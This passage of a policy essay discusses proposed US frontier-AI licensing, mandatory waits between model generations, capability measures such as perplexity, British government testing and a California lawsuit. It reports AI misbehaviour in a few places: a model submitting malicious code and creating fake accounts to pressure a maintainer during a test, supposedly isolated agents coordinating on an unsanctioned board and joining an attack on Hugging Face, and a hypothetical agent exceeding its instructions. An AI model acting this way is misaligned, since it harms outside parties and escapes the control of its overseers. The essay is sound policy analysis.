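On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a federal law much closer to licensing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for the law. A developer would have to assess a new model's risks before training it and before using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the model. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

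The most unusual part would require a developer that had trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait. AI models already do much of the work of building their successors, and Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which models would eventually do all of it without people understanding the result.

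Amodei wants this law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to leave existing liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points.

Anthropic has also begun testing a 14-day version of the wait. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

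Critics who want a slower pace doubt that the waits would achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay held back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one.

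These figures depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up AI research, which nobody has been able to test. The reason for the small effect is still convincing, and it suggests that the waits are more useful for testing models than for slowing AI development. Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and to pause that research while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. Lifland does support the power to block models. He expects the decisions to be contested, because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but he thinks this is better than letting the companies decide.

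### Whether the plan would amount to capture

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is mainly about cost. In VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), he argues that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses with many small custom models can't. He had already objected in October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI, and Sacks expected it to cover much smaller companies eventually.

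He has a point about the threshold. At the chip speed and rental price used above for Apertus, the Swiss public model, 10²⁵ operations cost about $17 million, and the price is falling. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's computing bill, but more than a startup with one model at the threshold would spend on its final training run.

A legislature can ease the burden on smaller companies without dropping the rules. California's revenue threshold already exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, and a federal law could raise its computing threshold as training gets cheaper. Belfield expected this when he proposed rules that would apply to only a few companies. The waiting period would also mostly affect the leading companies, since it applies to models that advance the frontier, and a startup a year behind would not have to wait.

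Exempting small companies also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Moving the threshold to address this objection strengthens Sacks's, so no threshold can fully satisfy both.

Large companies sometimes support rules because the rules hurt competitors, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this. But a rule that a company likes counts as regulatory capture only if it also harms the public. A more practical worry is that Anthropic would be helping to design its own inspections. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier version of Anthropic's proposals that dealt with part of this problem. Evaluators would be barred from having financial ties to the developer, and a system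 for rating and assigning them would keep developers from choosing a lenient one. Grenoble's trouble finding consultants without ties to the water companies suggests how hard it could be to find independent evaluators in a small field.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about government. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that even a partial government stake would let officials decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He would rely on broad taxes and generally applicable regulation instead. A licensing agency that could block models would have some of the same influence over private developers, so the wording of its powers and the right to appeal are very important.

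### Measuring how capable a model is

A rule that limits dangerous models needs a way to measure them. On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman said in a statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism would be right if developers judged their own safeguards, but not if an outside body did.

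OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's results in November and argued that all developers could use the measure for shared safety standards. Perplexity is useful because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training, and it helps to forecast how strong the model will be.

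Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures. The table shows approximate figures for four OpenAI models, taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. Higher capability scores are better.

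| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Developers could also change their measured loss by adjusting how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so a regulator can compare how fast two companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves.

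A cap on perplexity would still slow developers somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that models with published weights improved about half as fast when he compared only models with the same perplexity. He concludes that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, though the remaining pace could plausibly be 35 to 75 percent of what it would otherwise be. He is unsure whether this applies to the leading private models, especially if a cap gave their developers a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

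Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to game than a single number but also harder to write into law. Whatever the measure, a regulator would need to run some of the tests itself, because letting Southern Water take its own samples hid problems for years.

### British tests of private models

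Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, examines frontier models it doesn't own. On December 1, 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The network had no planted weakness, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 (UK AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, December 2026).

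The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the test provided an independent check on OpenAI's own claim, and the institute said the result supported the company's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models.

A government can therefore learn how dangerous a frontier developer's models are without owning the developer, but it needs skilled staff and a developer willing to switch off the safeguards. No British law requires developers to cooperate. The institute also can't stop a release, and it published these results about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

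Outsiders without this kind of relationship get much less. Tan and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice encourages developers to give evaluators access, sometimes with $1,000 or more in credits. At $168 a run, $1,000 would pay for about six attempts at the British test.

Testing can itself cause harm. In a July 2026 test for which the institute had left internet access on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). A public agency that tests dangerous models needs the same containment skills as the companies it examines.

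### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a containment failure that July, in which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

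The state has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger and did too little about it, but it did not have to predict this attack or write a rule against it beforehand. It has unusually good evidence from METR, an independent evaluator, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents that no inspector has seen.

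The suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. By then, OpenAI will have replaced these models several times. The prospect of paying damages can still make other developers more careful, but it is a weaker deterrent against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $500 billion of damage, victims would bear at least $400 billion of it. This is the main reason to combine liability with rules that apply before any harm occurs, as Amodei proposes.

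### A model that fails a safety test

Suppose a developer wants to release a new AI agent. The safety standard allows the agent to exceed its instructions in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, but in the test it does so in 8. The developer thinks eight more weeks of training would fix the problem.

| | Private developer with a license | Public operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency, subject to appeal in court | The operator's board or a minister |
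| On what information | The developer's results, and whatever outside testers can check | Its own staff's results, which managers may soften before ministers see them |
| Who pays for delay | Shareholders, and customers who wanted the model | Taxpayers, and customers who wanted the model |
| Who pays for harm | Shareholders up to the company's value, then the victims | Taxpayers if the law lets victims sue, otherwise the victims |

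Suppose the model would earn a profit of $100 million in its first week, and its weekly profit would then halve every 12 weeks as competitors overtook it. That is roughly how quickly frontier models lost revenue share on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied. Over its life, the model would earn about $1.7 billion. If competitors keep improving during an eight-week delay, the model starts eight weeks into that decline and earns 37 percent less, a loss of about $640 million.

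Suppose that an immediate release has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that costs $20 billion, and that the extra training would cut the chance to 1 percent. Waiting then prevents $800 million of harm on average, which is more than the delay would cost the developer. But if the developer expects to pay for only half of any harm, waiting saves it only $400 million on average, which is less than the delay would cost, so it would rather release the model now.

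An agency that counted all the harm would refuse permission. These figures understate the case for refusal, because much of the $640 million would go to competitors rather than be lost to the country. The delay would also cost the developer less if its competitors had to pass the same test.

However, nobody knows the chance of an accident this precisely. If it were 3 percent instead of 5, waiting would prevent only $400 million of harm, and the agency would have a much harder decision. The agency's best information about that chance would probably come from the developer, which has $640 million at stake. Evaluators inside the company would be most useful here, because they could see the failed tests as well as the ones the developer chose to report.

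The agency could also be slow. If it took 12 weeks to check the corrected model, the developer would lose sales because the agency had too few staff. A deadline like the one in the federal framework would prevent this, but if the agency missed it, the model would go on sale unchecked and put the public at risk. The government could avoid both problems by charging developers a fee large enough to pay for prompt testing, as drug regulators do.

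Under public operation, the same delay would cost the treasury up to $640 million. The government would have reason to count harm to all its citizens, whether or not they could sue, so a minister who weighed everything would wait. But a minister might have promised the model to the armed forces or want to announce it before an election, and might give little weight to harm to people abroad. The operator's engineers would know more about the fault than a licensing agency could, but their careers would depend on the people who wanted the launch.

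A government could require its own operator to get a license from the same agency that licenses private developers. The operator would then have to show its test results to people who don't work for it. A minister who wanted to overrule a refusal to grant the license should have to do so in public.
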